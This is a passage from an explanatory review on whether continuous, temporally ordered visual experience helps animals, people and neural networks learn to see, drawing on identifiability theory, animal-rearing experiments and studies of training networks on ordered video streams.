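Augmentation makes positive pairs by editing photographs, typically by cropping them, flipping them or changing their colours. These edits reproduce a fair amount of what happens in video. A tighter crop resembles a step towards a cup, and a darker copy resembles dimmer light. Some edits go beyond everyday experience, such as turning a kitchen purple.

Cropping a photograph or changing its colours can only rework the pixels already in it. Turning a cup will reveal a handle hidden behind it, which no crop can do.

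The same goes for occlusion, when one object passes in front of another. An editing program can paste a grey square over the cup, but it cannot show a milk carton sliding in front of the cup and the cup reappearing as the carton moves on. Stretching a picture of a jumper doesn't show how the wool folds when somebody picks it up. Brightening every pixel doesn't reproduce the effect of moving the lamp, which shifts the highlight on the glaze and the shadow inside the cup in a way that depends on the cup's shape and material.

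These variations could also come from sources other than time. A ring of cameras could photograph every side of the cup at once, and graphics software could light a digital model of it from any direction. A child has neither of these, and her two eyes, a few centimetres apart, provide only slightly different views. To see the back of a cup, she has to wait for it to turn, turn it herself or walk round it.

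Augmentation also requires someone to decide in advance which features to ignore. An engineer who changes colours at random has decided that colour does not matter, which is reasonable for cups but unhelpful for telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. With neighbouring frames, nobody has to make that decision. A tomato stays red as it rolls across the table, so a network can learn to ignore its position but still register its colour.

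### Motion, depth and prediction

All these methods learn which images belong together. Consecutive frames also contain information about what is inside each image.

One cue that consecutive frames provide is common motion, which Gestalt psychologists called common fate. When a hand pulls a cup across a patterned tablecloth, the cup's rim, handle and painted flowers all move together while the cloth stays still, which is strong evidence for where the cup ends. In a photograph, the flowers might as easily belong to the cloth. This cue can mislead for a while, because the hand also moves with the cup until it lets go.

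Motion parallax gives depth. When an observer moves sideways by a distance d, a stationary point straight ahead at distance Z shifts in her view by an angle of about

θ ≈ d / Z

with θ in radians. If a toddler moves her head 10 centimetres, a cup half a metre away shifts by about 11 degrees and a wall four metres away by 1.4 degrees. The ratio of the two shifts shows that the wall is eight times as far away as the cup. To get the distances in metres, she also has to know how far her head moved, which she can feel but which a network watching the video has to estimate.

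The formula assumes that the scene is still and that the observer changes position. If she only rotates her eyes, everything shifts by the same angle and she learns nothing about depth. If a cat walks past as she moves, it will appear at the wrong distance unless she allows for its motion. Single photographs also contain clues to depth, such as the known size of a cup, but a learner has to find out what those clues mean. She could work this out from parallax, which gives an independent estimate of distance for the same scene.

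Prediction is a more general source of information. A learner can guess the next frame from those it has seen and compare the guess with what arrives. The difference, called the prediction error, shows where the guess was wrong. A one-minute video of 1,800 frames allows 1,799 of these comparisons, and nobody has to label any of them. To predict what will appear as a cup turns, a network needs to represent something about the cup's shape.

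Photographs also offer prediction tasks, such as filling in hidden patches, but a learner cannot use them to test a guess about what happens when somebody pushes the cup towards the edge of the table. More tests do not necessarily mean more learning, however. In most frames hardly anything changes, so a network can score well by copying the previous frame. At other moments, such as just before the cat jumps, the future is uncertain, and a network that minimises its average error in pixels will produce a blur of all the places where the cat might land.

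### Recovering the hidden causes

Mathematicians have asked a more basic question: do unrelated pictures contain enough information to reveal what produced them, even if there are infinitely many? Suppose that each picture x results from a few hidden causes s, such as the position of a cup, its angle and the brightness of the lamp. An unknown function f turns these causes into pixels:

x = f(s)

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering s from x that assumes the causes vary independently. When f is linear, so that each pixel is a weighted sum of the causes, this is possible as long as no more than one cause follows a bell curve. But images do not combine their causes linearly, because moving a cup slightly can switch a pixel from white china to brown table.

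In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved that nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from a nonlinear mixture of them, has no unique solution when the data are i.i.d. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) explains that for any two variables, one can construct a function of both that is independent of the first.

The heights and weights of a large group of people illustrate the construction. Suppose we rank each person's weight among people of the same height. Tall and short people are equally likely to be at the 70th percentile, or any other, so the percentile is independent of height. Height and percentile together determine each person's weight exactly, so they qualify as two independent causes of the data. But we could also start with weight and rank each person's height among people of the same weight. Both accounts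 fit the data perfectly, and neither has to be related to the real causes, such as genes and diet. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), there are infinitely many other solutions.

The review *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) stresses that this counterexample assumes i.i.d. data. Consecutive frames are not i.i.d., and the extra structure can rule out the false solutions. According to the review, a 2014 paper based on slowness probably gave the first proof for general nonlinear mixing. That proof required every cause to have different statistical properties, which the review considers rather unrealistic.

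In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) used a different kind of temporal structure. They assumed that each cause varies more in some stretches of time than in others. For example, the cup might move a lot under steady light in one stretch and barely move under flickering light in another. Their method cuts the recording into segments and trains a network to identify which segment each moment came from. Time-contrastive learning is closer to the episode-identification task in Orhan's 2021 study and, despite its name, does not use neighbouring frames as positive pairs.

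To do the task perfectly, the network has to capture how the distribution of the data differs between segments, and those differences come entirely from the causes. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved that the network's features are then linear mixtures of a simple function of each cause, such as its square. Ordinary linear ICA can undo these mixtures. The proof requires f to be smooth and invertible and the causes to be independent. It also requires the causes' variability to change across segments in sufficiently different ways, which takes at least one more segment than there are causes.

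Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, relied on the fact that changes in real video are sparse, which means that most are small but a few are very large. They found this pattern in more than 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects in YouTube clips and footage from cars.

Sparse changes solve a problem that slowness alone does not. If a cup's horizontal and vertical positions both follow the same bell curve, plotting its positions from many photographs gives a round cloud, which looks the same however one rotates the axes. Slow feature analysis does not help if the two positions also change equally fast. Wiskott (2003), in a theoretical paper also called *Slow Feature Analysis*, proved that rotating features with equal Δ into each other gives an equally good solution.

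If the cup now jumps two units sideways, the changes are 2 and 0 on the true axes, and √2 and √2 on axes rotated by 45 degrees. The squares add up to 4 in both cases, so a learner that minimises squared changes has no basis for choosing between them. But the absolute changes add up to 2 on the true axes and about 2.8 on the rotated ones, so a learner that minimises absolute changes will choose the true axes.

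Klindt and colleagues generalised this by making the probability of a change of size c proportional to exp(−λ|c|^α), where a smaller α means sparser changes and α = 2 gives a bell curve. They proved that if α is below 2, a model that exactly reproduces the distribution of neighbouring frames must have found the true causes, apart from their order and signs. An α of about 0.5 fitted the videos best.

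### What the theorems leave open

These results make the link claim more plausible because they show that temporal links can contain information missing from i.i.d. pictures. They do not support the order claim, because one method needs only frame pairs and the other only segment labels, and shuffling preserves both.

These results also don't estimate how much data a child or a network would save. Hyvärinen and Morioka assume an infinite amount of data. Klindt and colleagues assume a perfect match between the model and the true distribution, and concede that this is unlikely with a finite sample. They also assume that the causes are independent, although their own measurements show that an object that moves often changes its apparent size as well. A problem can be solvable in principle and still require more video than anyone sees in a lifetime. In Hyvärinen and Morioka's simulations with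 20 causes, the network became harder to train as the mixing became more nonlinear.

A network can also see well without recovering the true causes of an image. It can tell cups from bowls, for example, without representing the angle of the cup and the position of the lamp as separate numbers. The best networks trained on shuffled photographs recognise objects very well, and the 1999 theorem does not imply that they should fail.

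Time is one of several things that can make the causes recoverable. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* lists the label of an experimental condition as another kind of side information that can do this, and describes methods that compare multiple views of the same thing. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) shows that suitable restrictions on f can be enough without side information. Two crops of one photograph are also multiple views, and comparing them can separate what the cropping changed from what it didn't. But cropping a picture of a cup changes neither the cup's identity nor its angle, so comparing the crops can't help a learner tell the two apart. If the cup turned in a child's hand for a few seconds, its angle would change but its identity would stay the same.

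## Do animals and people need continuous vision in order to learn to see?

Consecutive frames can show which views belong to the same object, but brains may not use them this way. One way to test this is to raise an animal in an environment where what it sees at one moment is unrelated to what it sees next.

### Rats raised on scrambled films

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Many of its cells respond to bars or edges at one particular angle. A simple cell responds only if the bar is also in the right place and has the right contrast, such as light on dark. A complex cell tolerates shifts in position and responds to both light and dark bars, according to a teaching page from Hanover College.

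Physiologists tell simple cells from complex cells by moving stripes across a cell's patch of the visual field. A simple cell's output rises and falls as the stripes pass, while a complex cell's output stays fairly steady. Dähne and colleagues give the usual criterion, which classes a cell as complex if the size of this fluctuation divided by the average response is less than one.

Theories of learning suggest that simple and complex cells develop in different ways. A network can develop features like those of simple cells from unrelated photographs by learning to represent each photograph with only a few active cells. Complex cells are harder to get this way, and most models of them, such as the trace rule and slow feature analysis, rely on the order in which images appear. If the theories are right, scrambling the order of what an animal sees should damage its complex cells but spare its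 simple ones.

Matteucci and Zoccolan (2020), in *Unsupervised experience with temporal continuity of the visual environment*, tested this prediction on newborn rats. The rats lived in the dark except for sessions in a transparent cage surrounded by monitors. One group watched natural films, and the other watched the same films with the frames shuffled. This continued throughout the critical period, when experience affects the visual cortex most. Zoccolan (2019), in *Unsupervised temporal learning governs the development of complex cells*, gives the length of this period as 60 days. The researchers then used electrodes to record from cells in V1.

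The rats raised on scrambled films had considerably fewer complex cells, and these cells were worse at signalling an edge's angle when its position changed. Their simple cells developed normally. Matteucci, Piasini and Zoccolan (2024), in *Unsupervised learning of mid-level visual representations*, add that cells in the two groups were tuned to angle equally sharply.

Both groups of rats saw the same frames, which matters because changing what an animal sees can also change its brain. In an experiment described by Petrova (2026) in *Brain wiring adapts to match restricted sight in goggle wearing mice*, feedback connections in the visual system adapted to the patterns that the mice saw. Only the timing differed between the groups of rats, so the rat experiment is good evidence for the link claim, at least at one early stage of vision.

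The experiment isn't quite conclusive, though. Scrambling single frames removes both their natural order and the continuity between them, and a third group that watched short clips in shuffled order would have separated the two effects. Scrambled films also flicker, because the whole picture changes abruptly with every frame. The simple cells were healthy, so flicker probably didn't cause general damage, but complex cells might be more sensitive to it. The experiment also measured neurons and didn't test how well the rats could recognise anything.

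In other animals too, some aspects of vision need continuity to develop and others don't. *A Structured Model of Video Reproduces Primary Visual Cortical Organisation* cites research on cats raised under a strobe light that flashed eight times a second, which made the world look like a series of stills. Their simple cells responded to larger areas than usual but otherwise kept their spatial structure. *Early development of direction selectivity in higher visual cortex* examined ferret cells that respond to movement in one direction but not the other. In V1, these cells needed experience of moving patterns to develop their preference, but in a higher area that specialises in motion, stationary flashing patterns were enough.

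### Smooth input before the eyes open

The rats raised on scrambled films still had some complex cells. Retinal waves may partly explain this, since they were enough to produce complex cells in the simulation by Dähne and colleagues. In mice, the waves occur in the first two weeks after birth. In humans, any equivalent training would have to happen in the womb.

Dähne and colleagues cite studies in which chemically blocking the waves severely impaired the development of cells tuned to particular angles. But blocking the waves removes the activity altogether, so we can't tell from these studies whether its smoothness was important. A more direct test would keep the same activity but scramble its timing.

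Waves alone also can't explain how complex cells develop. The rats in both groups presumably had normal waves, because the films could have no effect until their eyes opened, yet those raised on scrambled films ended up with fewer complex cells. Continuous vision must have helped either to build complex cells or to preserve those that the waves had already built. The second possibility fits a broader pattern that Matteucci and colleagues describe, in which much of V1's tuning is present when the eyes open, but sharpening and maintaining it requires visual experience.

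The order of these two stages also seems to matter. *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex* found that opening ferrets' eyes too early led to abnormal responses in V1. This partly supports the claim about order, but only over the longer timescale of development.

### Chicks that have seen only one object

Recognising a cup from behind takes much more than a complex cell's tolerance for a small shift in an edge. Newly hatched chicks are unusually convenient for experiments on whole objects. They need no parent, so an experimenter can control everything they see from the moment they hatch. They also imprint, which means they become attached to an object they see early in life and try to stay near it. A chick can therefore show which object it recognises without any training.

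Justin and Samantha Wood raise each chick alone in a chamber with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object the chick sees is a virtual one on the screens. In the second week, one screen shows that object from new angles while the other shows an unfamiliar object, and a camera tracks where the chick spends its time.

*The Development of Invariant Object Recognition Requires Visual Experience With Temporally Smooth Objects* (Wood and Wood, 2018) used this method and found that chicks raised with a smoothly changing object became better at recognising their object from new viewpoints than chicks raised with one whose views changed abruptly. *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition* likewise found that recognition developed in smooth environments and was impaired in non-smooth ones. In another experiment that Matteucci and colleagues review, the faster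 the object had rotated, the less well recognition carried over to new views.

However, the Woods' own earlier work shows that "requires" is too strong, because chicks can learn something about an object's shape without smooth motion. In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015), ten chicks spent their first week with an object that appeared in just three views, 15 degrees apart, and jumped from one to the next every second. In the test, the familiar object appeared from up to 60 degrees away in two directions, while the unfamiliar object always appeared in the frontal pose that the chick was used to, so a chick that matched pixels would tend to choose the wrong screen. The chicks still preferred their own object, though on only 59% of trials, where chance was 50%.

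It is also unclear why smoothness helps chicks. Every view a chick saw before the test showed the same object, so closeness in time gave no information about which views belonged together. A trace rule, which needs views to be close together in time but not in sequence, should have worked fairly well even with abrupt changes. Small changes may make it easier to match the parts of one view to the parts of the next. Or chicks may simply pay less attention to an object that changes abruptly, or imprint on it less strongly.

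Chicks' viewing preferences therefore matter. Wood had reported that chicks with equal exposure to slowly and quickly rotating objects came to prefer the slow ones, and inferred that slow objects help them build accurate representations. Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, tried to replicate this with one object that turned every 5 seconds and another that turned every 1.25 seconds. With a blue cube, the chicks spent 55% of their time near the fast version, which was not significantly different from chance. With irregular shapes like Wood's, they spent 58% of their time near the fast version, a statistically very strong preference.

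Lemaire then suspected that the frame rate explained why their results differed from Wood's. Some chicks can see flicker at up to 115 flashes a second, so a film at Wood's 24 frames a second might look to them like a series of stills. But when Lemaire slowed the films to that rate, the chicks again preferred the fast objects. The remaining possible explanations are the monitors that Wood used and differences between strains of chick.

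This failure to replicate removes one piece of supporting evidence, but it doesn't overturn the recognition results, since a chick could be drawn to fast objects and still learn more from slow ones. The point about flicker also applies more widely. If chicks see 24 frames a second as separate pictures, a "smooth" film at that rate shows them small jumps rather than continuous motion.

### Misleading links in adult brains

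Adults already know how to see, so experiments on them can't show what a newborn needs. But these experiments can test whether the brain keeps using temporal links, and they allow much finer control.

In 2008, Nuo Li and James DiCarlo recorded from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area where many neurons respond to a preferred object across a range of positions and sizes. The researchers sometimes replaced an object with a different one while a monkey's eyes were moving towards it, but only when the object was at one particular position. If the brain links views that occur close together in time, it should start to treat the first object at that position as a view of the second.

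As predicted, a neuron that had preferred one object to another began to lose that preference, but only at the swapped position. In *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation* (Li and DiCarlo, 2010), the same approach worked for size, with one object turning into another as it grew or shrank. The effect was detectable after 100 exposures, or about 15 minutes, and after about two hours some preferences had reversed. Matteucci and colleagues note that the effect didn't depend on the size or timing of the monkeys' rewards, or on whether the monkeys were paying attention to the objects.

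In *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021) asked whether such changes affect what people can recognise. They tested how well 174 people, recruited online, could tell two faces apart in pictures shown for a tenth of a second. Between tests, the participants watched pairs of images in quick succession, one medium-sized and one large. Some participants saw the same face in both images of a pair, while for others the face changed along with the size.

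People who saw matching pairs became better at telling the large faces apart, and people who saw swapped pairs became worse. Performance barely changed for small versions of the same faces or for faces that had not appeared in the pairs. A third group improved after seeing matching pairs, then got worse after seeing swapped ones. Because the matching and swapped pairs used the same kinds of image, the pairing must have caused the opposite results. This is probably the cleanest evidence that living learners can learn something about identity from which images appear close together in time, rather than from the images themselves.

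Jia and colleagues also built a model of the inferior temporal cortex. They set its learning rule using the monkey recordings, and the model then largely predicted the direction, size and time course of the changes in people's behaviour. They didn't record from the participants' brains, so the connection between the neurons and the behaviour is indirect. They chose faces that were moderately hard to tell apart, because they couldn't have measured much change in a very easy task.

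People may not need to see an object's views in a natural sequence to learn to recognise it. According to Matteucci and colleagues, several experiments found that people got better at recognising rotated objects after seeing different views close together in time, even in random order. A natural sequence helped more when there were only a few views. Other experiments, in which one face gradually turned into another as it rotated, found an effect only when the change was smooth. The results may differ because some studies used faces and others used unfamiliar three-dimensional shapes. Seeing the views close together in time seems essential in these experiments, while a smooth sequence is often just helpful.

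The same kind of retraining failed in V1. In *Unsupervised Temporal Contiguity Experience Does Not Break the Invariance of Orientation Selectivity*, Crijns, Kaliukhovich and colleagues (2019) showed eight adult rats pairs of striped patterns, for 200 milliseconds each. Within each pair, the stripes became finer or coarser. For some rats, the stripes also turned by 90 degrees whenever the pair included the finest pattern, and for the others, whenever it included the coarsest. If V1 learns the way the inferior temporal cortex does, its cells should have become worse at distinguishing the two angles at whichever of these stripe widths was paired with the turn.

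Crijns and colleagues compared 239 neurons recorded before the training with 234 recorded afterwards, and found no significant change at either the swapped or the unswapped width. The cells responded more strongly to the second pattern when its angle had changed, so they did detect the swaps. The researchers calculated that they had an 80 to 90% chance of detecting an effect like the one in monkeys, which was a drop of about half. That calculation treats the neurons as independent, though they came from only eight animals, so the true chance was probably lower. The study could also have missed a much smaller effect.

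This null result is compatible with the effect of scrambled films on young rats. Matteucci and colleagues suggest that V1 learns its basic features early in life and then keeps them, while higher areas remain adaptable because adults keep seeing new objects. The two experiments also tested different abilities. The films affected tolerance to an edge's position, whereas Crijns and colleagues tried to disrupt tolerance to the width of stripes. Testing both abilities at both ages would show whether age explains the different results.

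### People who gained sight late

Raising a child on scrambled films would be unethical, so the closest human evidence comes from people who were born blind and gained sight years later. The neuroscientist Pawan Sinha founded Project Prakash, which arranges treatment for such people in India, most of whom have cataracts, and studies how their vision develops.

In *Visual parsing after recovery from blindness* (2009), Ostrovsky, Meyers and colleagues followed three people, aged 7 to 29, who had been treated for blindness. Soon after treatment, all three could pick out separate shapes but struggled when shapes overlapped. When they saw the outlines of two overlapping squares, they tended to treat every enclosed region as a separate object. They also tended to divide single objects in photographs into patches of different colour and brightness.

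Once a shape moved, the participants could see which parts of it belonged together, because those parts moved together (a cue called common fate). Motion also seemed to help them learn what particular things look like, since the objects they recognised in still photographs tended to be ones that often move, such as animals and vehicles.

After 10 to 18 months of sight, the participants could also correctly divide many still pictures into objects. A natural explanation is that they learned this from motion. When a cow walked past a fence, its movement showed where the cow ended, so the participants could learn which contours usually mark such a boundary in a still picture. In *What we observe in early life teaches our brain how to see* (Sexton), Zoccolan mentions rehabilitation programmes that already apply this principle, using moving geometric shapes to teach patients to distinguish objects.

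But three people are a small sample, and all of them saw both moving and still scenes throughout. They might have learned to use still contours eventually without help from motion, for instance by touching things and finding out where they ended. The evidence that motion is the first cue people can use is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it helps them learn to use the others.

### Does continuity save data?

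Zoccolan also suggests, in Sexton's article, that learning methods like the brain's could train artificial vision systems faster and more efficiently. That may be true, but the rat experiment doesn't test it. Both groups watched films for the same period, and the researchers compared their cells at the end. The rats raised on scrambled films might have caught up with another month of viewing, or might never have caught up. We could say how many hours of viewing continuity had saved only if they would eventually have caught up.

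To measure how much continuity reduces the experience an animal needs, an experimenter would have to vary the amount of experience as well as its continuity. For example, if rats that watched normal films for 20 days had as many complex cells as rats that watched scrambled films for 60 days, continuity would have cut the viewing time needed for that one kind of cell by two thirds.

How efficiently the chicks seem to learn could depend on whether we count distinct images or presentations. Those in the 2015 experiment learned from only three distinct images. But at one image a second, a week contains about 600,000 presentations of a single object, nearly half the number of pictures in ImageNet, though a chick may have slept through many of them.

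Jia and colleagues come closest to measuring a learning rate, because they tested people repeatedly as the exposures built up. The effect levelled off after about 800 pairs, or less than three minutes of pictures. That is quick, but these were adults adjusting an ability they already had. The experiment also had no group that saw the same faces one at a time with long gaps between them, so we can't know how many more pictures people would have needed if the faces hadn't appeared close together in time.

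## Does learning from a stream in its natural order help or hurt a network?

Researchers can test whether natural order helps by training two identical networks on the same recording, one in order and the other shuffled. Over minutes and hours, the network trained in natural order usually learns less. Researchers disagree about why, and better methods have recovered much of the loss.

### How much is an hour of video worth?

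Suppose we want to estimate the average brightness of a toddler's surroundings from her head camera. An hour at five frames a second gives 18,000 measurements, but each is almost the same as the last. *Effective sample size*, a page in the manual for the statistics program Stan, defines the term as the number of independent measurements that would give an equally precise estimate.

Let ρ be the correlation between neighbouring frames, and suppose that it falls to ρ² for frames two steps apart, ρ³ for three, and so on. In a long recording, the variance of the average is then larger than it would be for independent frames by a factor of

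1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

The effective sample size of n frames is therefore about

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

If ρ = 0.99, the 18,000 frames are worth about 90 independent ones, or one for every 40 seconds of video. Filming faster doesn't help. At 30 frames a second, the hour contains 108,000 frames, but the correlation between neighbouring frames rises to 0.998, so they are still worth about 90 independent ones.

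*Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) uses the same formula to fairly compare networks trained on different sequences. A sequence with a correlation of 0.8 needs 18,000 observations to match 3,000 observations with a correlation of 0.2.

The formula illustrates the effect of redundancy, but it isn't a law for deep networks. It applies to the average of a single number, such as brightness, and two frames with the same brightness might show different things, such as the front and back of a cup. It also doesn't measure the effect of order on learning. The average of 18,000 numbers is the same in any order, so the hour would still be equivalent to 90 independent frames if it were shuffled.

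Order matters because a network updates its weights after every batch, and a batch of 256 consecutive frames covers only 51 seconds of an hour of video.

In theory, a learner can overcome this problem if it trains for long enough. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent under Markov Randomness*, studied samples from a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the current one. They proved that gradient descent converges nearly as fast on these samples as on independent ones, slower only by a logarithmic factor that depends on how quickly the influence of the starting state fades. A toddler moving back and forth between the kitchen and the garden roughly fits this description, but permanent changes, such as outgrowing her cot, do not.

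### Correlated gradients and forgetting

While the toddler stays in the kitchen, successive gradients are correlated. Many optimisers use momentum, which makes this problem worse by adding a running average of past gradients to each step. Momentum smooths out noise when the data are shuffled, but on a stream it can keep pushing the weights in the wrong direction. Carreira and colleagues compared common optimisers on video streams and found that those without momentum did considerably better.

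When the toddler goes outside, the network may also forget what it learned in the kitchen. It stores everything it has learned in the same weights, and the gradients from garden frames are computed without regard to what those weights did before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. Shuffled training largely avoids it because kitchen frames keep appearing among the garden ones.

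### Keeping a store of old frames

One remedy is replay, in which a network trains on stored past experience while new experience arrives. In *The Challenges of Continuous Self-Supervised Learning*, Purushwalkam, Morgado and Gupta gave a network a replay buffer of limited size, from which the training program draws each batch at random.

They first tried it on 20 million photographs from the website Flickr, which are much less alike than video frames. A network that used each photograph once reached 32.3% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe. Another also received them in a single pass, but kept the latest 64,000 in a buffer and used each about ten times. It reached 41.8%, practically the same as the 41.9% reached by a network that made ten full passes. A learner can therefore do well with a single pass if it can keep each picture for a while and reuse it.

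Learning from video was much harder. The researchers used KrishnaCam, a set of recordings from nine months of a graduate student's life. Ordinary training on the frames in order reached 0.4% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing. A buffer of the latest 64,000 frames raised this only to 1.7%, because most of the frames in it were near-duplicates.

Purushwalkam and colleagues then changed the rule for deleting frames. Whenever the buffer is full, their program removes the stored frame that is most similar to another stored frame. Forty views of one bus seat soon shrink to a few, while the only picture of a zebra stays. With this minimum-redundancy buffer, the network reached 17.9%, close to the 19.2% for training on the frames in random order.

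The new rule also reduced forgetting. The researchers divided 14 million ImageNet pictures into four groups of related categories and presented the groups in sequence, with gradual transitions. Every network lost accuracy on the earlier groups, but the one with the minimum-redundancy buffer lost the least.

Theory also supports replay. *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* (2020) shows that for a simple linear problem with correlated data, a method similar to replay does significantly better than ordinary gradient descent. But none of this supports the claim that natural order helps learning, because replay works by mixing moments that were far apart in the stream.

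### Learning without a store

Carreira and colleagues tried to train without a buffer by dropping momentum and updating the weights less often. Their method matched standard training on shuffled video, but only when the standard method used a batch size of one, which removes most of the benefit of a varied batch.

In one task, Carreira and colleagues trained a network to predict the category of every pixel in an indoor scene a fraction of a second ahead. The score was the overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. On new video, their method scored 0.312 after training on the ordered stream. Standard training on shuffled video scored 0.302 with a batch size of one but 0.398 with a batch size of 16, even though it used the same number of frames. Their own method scored highest of all when trained on a shuffled stream. Comparing that result with its score on the ordered stream is a fairer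 test of order, because the learning method stays the same.

Learning in order lets a network adapt to its surroundings. If the only red thing in a room is a chair, the network can use redness to find the chair. Carreira and colleagues measured this adaptation by testing the network on the stream as it learned, and on this test their method usually beat shuffled training with a batch size of one. But such scores can be misleading, because a program that did not use the video and based each guess on the previous correct answer scored 0.547 on the pixel-labelling task, compared with 0.463 for their method. Adaptation can also make a network worse elsewhere. Networks that updated their weights very often tended to wrongly detect objects from the current room in pictures of other rooms.

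In *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients*, Han, Gokay and colleagues dealt with the correlated gradients directly. Their optimiser keeps a running average c of past gradients and subtracts from each new gradient g the part that lies along c:

u = g − [(g · c)/(c · c)] c

It then uses u instead of g to update the weights. If nothing in the kitchen has changed, g lies almost entirely along c, so u is close to zero and the weights barely move. If a cat walks in, the part of the gradient due to the cat remains in u. When the data are shuffled, successive gradients have little in common, so the subtraction has little effect.

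The researchers took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on a nearly two-hour video of a walk through Venice, with the frames in order. Afterwards, its linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet was 6.1% with a standard optimiser and 64.5% with the new one.

Even so, the walk lowered the network's score from 74.4% to 51.8% on another test, which classifies a picture by finding the most similar labelled pictures. A network that started from random weights learned very little from the walk, scoring 8.2% on the linear probe with the new optimiser and 3.5% without it.

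### Overlap or near-duplicates?

Similarity between consecutive batches can hurt learning, and so can similarity among the frames within a batch. Han and colleagues focused on similarity between batches. Martinović and colleagues tested the two separately in their September 2026 paper, which introduced the StreamMAE method.

Each batch consists of the frames inside a window that moves along the twelve-hour walk through London one frame at a time. Successive batches therefore share almost all their frames, and the frames within each batch look alike because they come from the same few minutes.

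As a control, the researchers shuffled ImageNet once and slid a window along the sequence, eight photographs at a time. Successive batches still overlapped almost completely, but each batch now contained unrelated photographs. A network trained on these batches reached 81.6% on ImageNet after further training with labels, compared with 81.5% for ordinary shuffled training. Overlap between batches was therefore harmless here, which suggests that the near-duplicates within each batch cause the damage.

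Some of Han and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation. In one experiment, they filled each batch with clips from different videos, and the next batch with the clips that followed them. Successive batches were therefore similar, even though each one was varied. The network recognised 30.3% of actions, compared with 46.1% for one whose batches took several consecutive clips from each video. On a second dataset, the difference was only about one percentage point. These networks processed clips rather than single frames, so the kind of similarity that matters may depend on the learner. Martinović and colleagues also found that when a masked autoencoder trained on their stream, successive gradients were slightly opposed rather than aligned, and that the orthogonal optimiser made the smaller of their two networks worse.

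StreamMAE is a masked autoencoder trained on more varied batches. It drops a random three quarters of the frames in each window and randomly alters the colours of the rest. Half the time, it also crops a frame to a region that has changed a lot since the previous frame. The table compares results for ViT-B, the larger network. Cityscapes tests how well a network labels every pixel in street scenes, scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct labels.

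| Training on the London walk | Cityscapes, after training with labels | ImageNet, with the network frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | not reported |
| Masked autoencoder, in order | 58.2 | 37.3% |
| Masked autoencoder, shuffled | 67.8 | 46.4% |
| StreamMAE, in order | 69.0 | 47.1% |

StreamMAE made up for the whole loss, which shows that a network can learn from an ordered stream as well as a standard network learns from shuffled data. Its small lead over the standard network doesn't show that order helps, though, because that network lacked StreamMAE's extra sources of variety. StreamMAE's encoder also processes one frame at a time, so it can't learn directly from how a scene changes. The method uses time only to find the moving parts of a frame, and two neighbouring frames are enough for that.

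Raising the rate from 3.75 to 15 frames a second gave StreamMAE four times as many frames from the same walk, but its Cityscapes score fell from 69.0 to 65.2. The effective sample size formula predicts no gain from the extra frames. The score probably fell because a window with the same number of frames now covered a quarter as much time, so its frames were even more alike. New footage helped more than repetition. Four passes through the London walk gave a score of 71.7, while about 50 hours of different walks gave 73.8.

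Although the network makes only one pass through the stream, each frame takes part in about 500 training steps because the window moves forward one frame at a time. The network never returns to a frame after it leaves the window.

A standard contrastive method did much worse than the masked autoencoder. After contrastive training on the stream, the smaller network reached 68.7% on ImageNet, compared with 71.9% without such training. Contrastive training pushes the representations of different frames in a batch apart, but many frames in a stream batch show the same street, so the network learns the opposite of slowness. The method might do better with neighbouring frames as positive pairs, but it would still need batches in which the other frames show something different.

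### Learning words in a single pass

A child hears most sentences only once. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) describes an earlier network that learned to match words with objects from 61 hours of video and speech, recorded by one child's head camera. But the network went through the shuffled data up to 400 times during training. That makes up to 24,400 hours of viewing, more than the 16,000 hours that LeCun estimates a four-year-old has been awake.

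Some researchers take such results as evidence against the view that children rely on innate knowledge of language. Jeffrey Bowers (2025), in *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, replies that this doesn't follow, because networks' training environments and learning resources are poorly matched to children's. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, interpret his argument as an objection to the hundreds of shuffled passes.

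BabyCL is an attempt to answer this question. The system goes through one child's recordings in chronological order, from the age of 6 months to 32 months. It learns to match each utterance to a frame filmed at the time. It also learns from the video alone, by matching two altered copies of a frame and by identifying which stretch of about three minutes a frame came from. It can revisit recent and older material stored in buffers.

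In the test, a network had to choose which of four pictures matched a word, so guessing would give 25%.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shuffled, 400 passes | 57.3% |
| In order, one pass, word matching only | 27.5% |
| In order, with about six uses of each item, word matching only | 36.4% |
| BabyCL | 43.4% |

A network can therefore learn some words without hundreds of shuffled passes, which weakens Bowers's objection if the question is only whether this is possible. But BabyCL's buffers can hold 60% of the recordings, and a child seems unlikely to remember anything like that much video in detail. When the researchers cut the video buffer to 12%, the system's best accuracy fell from 45.0% to 38.5%.

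The results are weaker evidence about order itself, because the shuffled network did better than BabyCL but also made far more passes through the data. A fair test would compare BabyCL with an identical system that received the same recordings shuffled and trained for the same number of steps. The weak one-pass result is also hard to interpret, because the main text describes that network as having no replay, while the appendix describes it as drawing its batches from stored data.

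### Starting with a young baby's view

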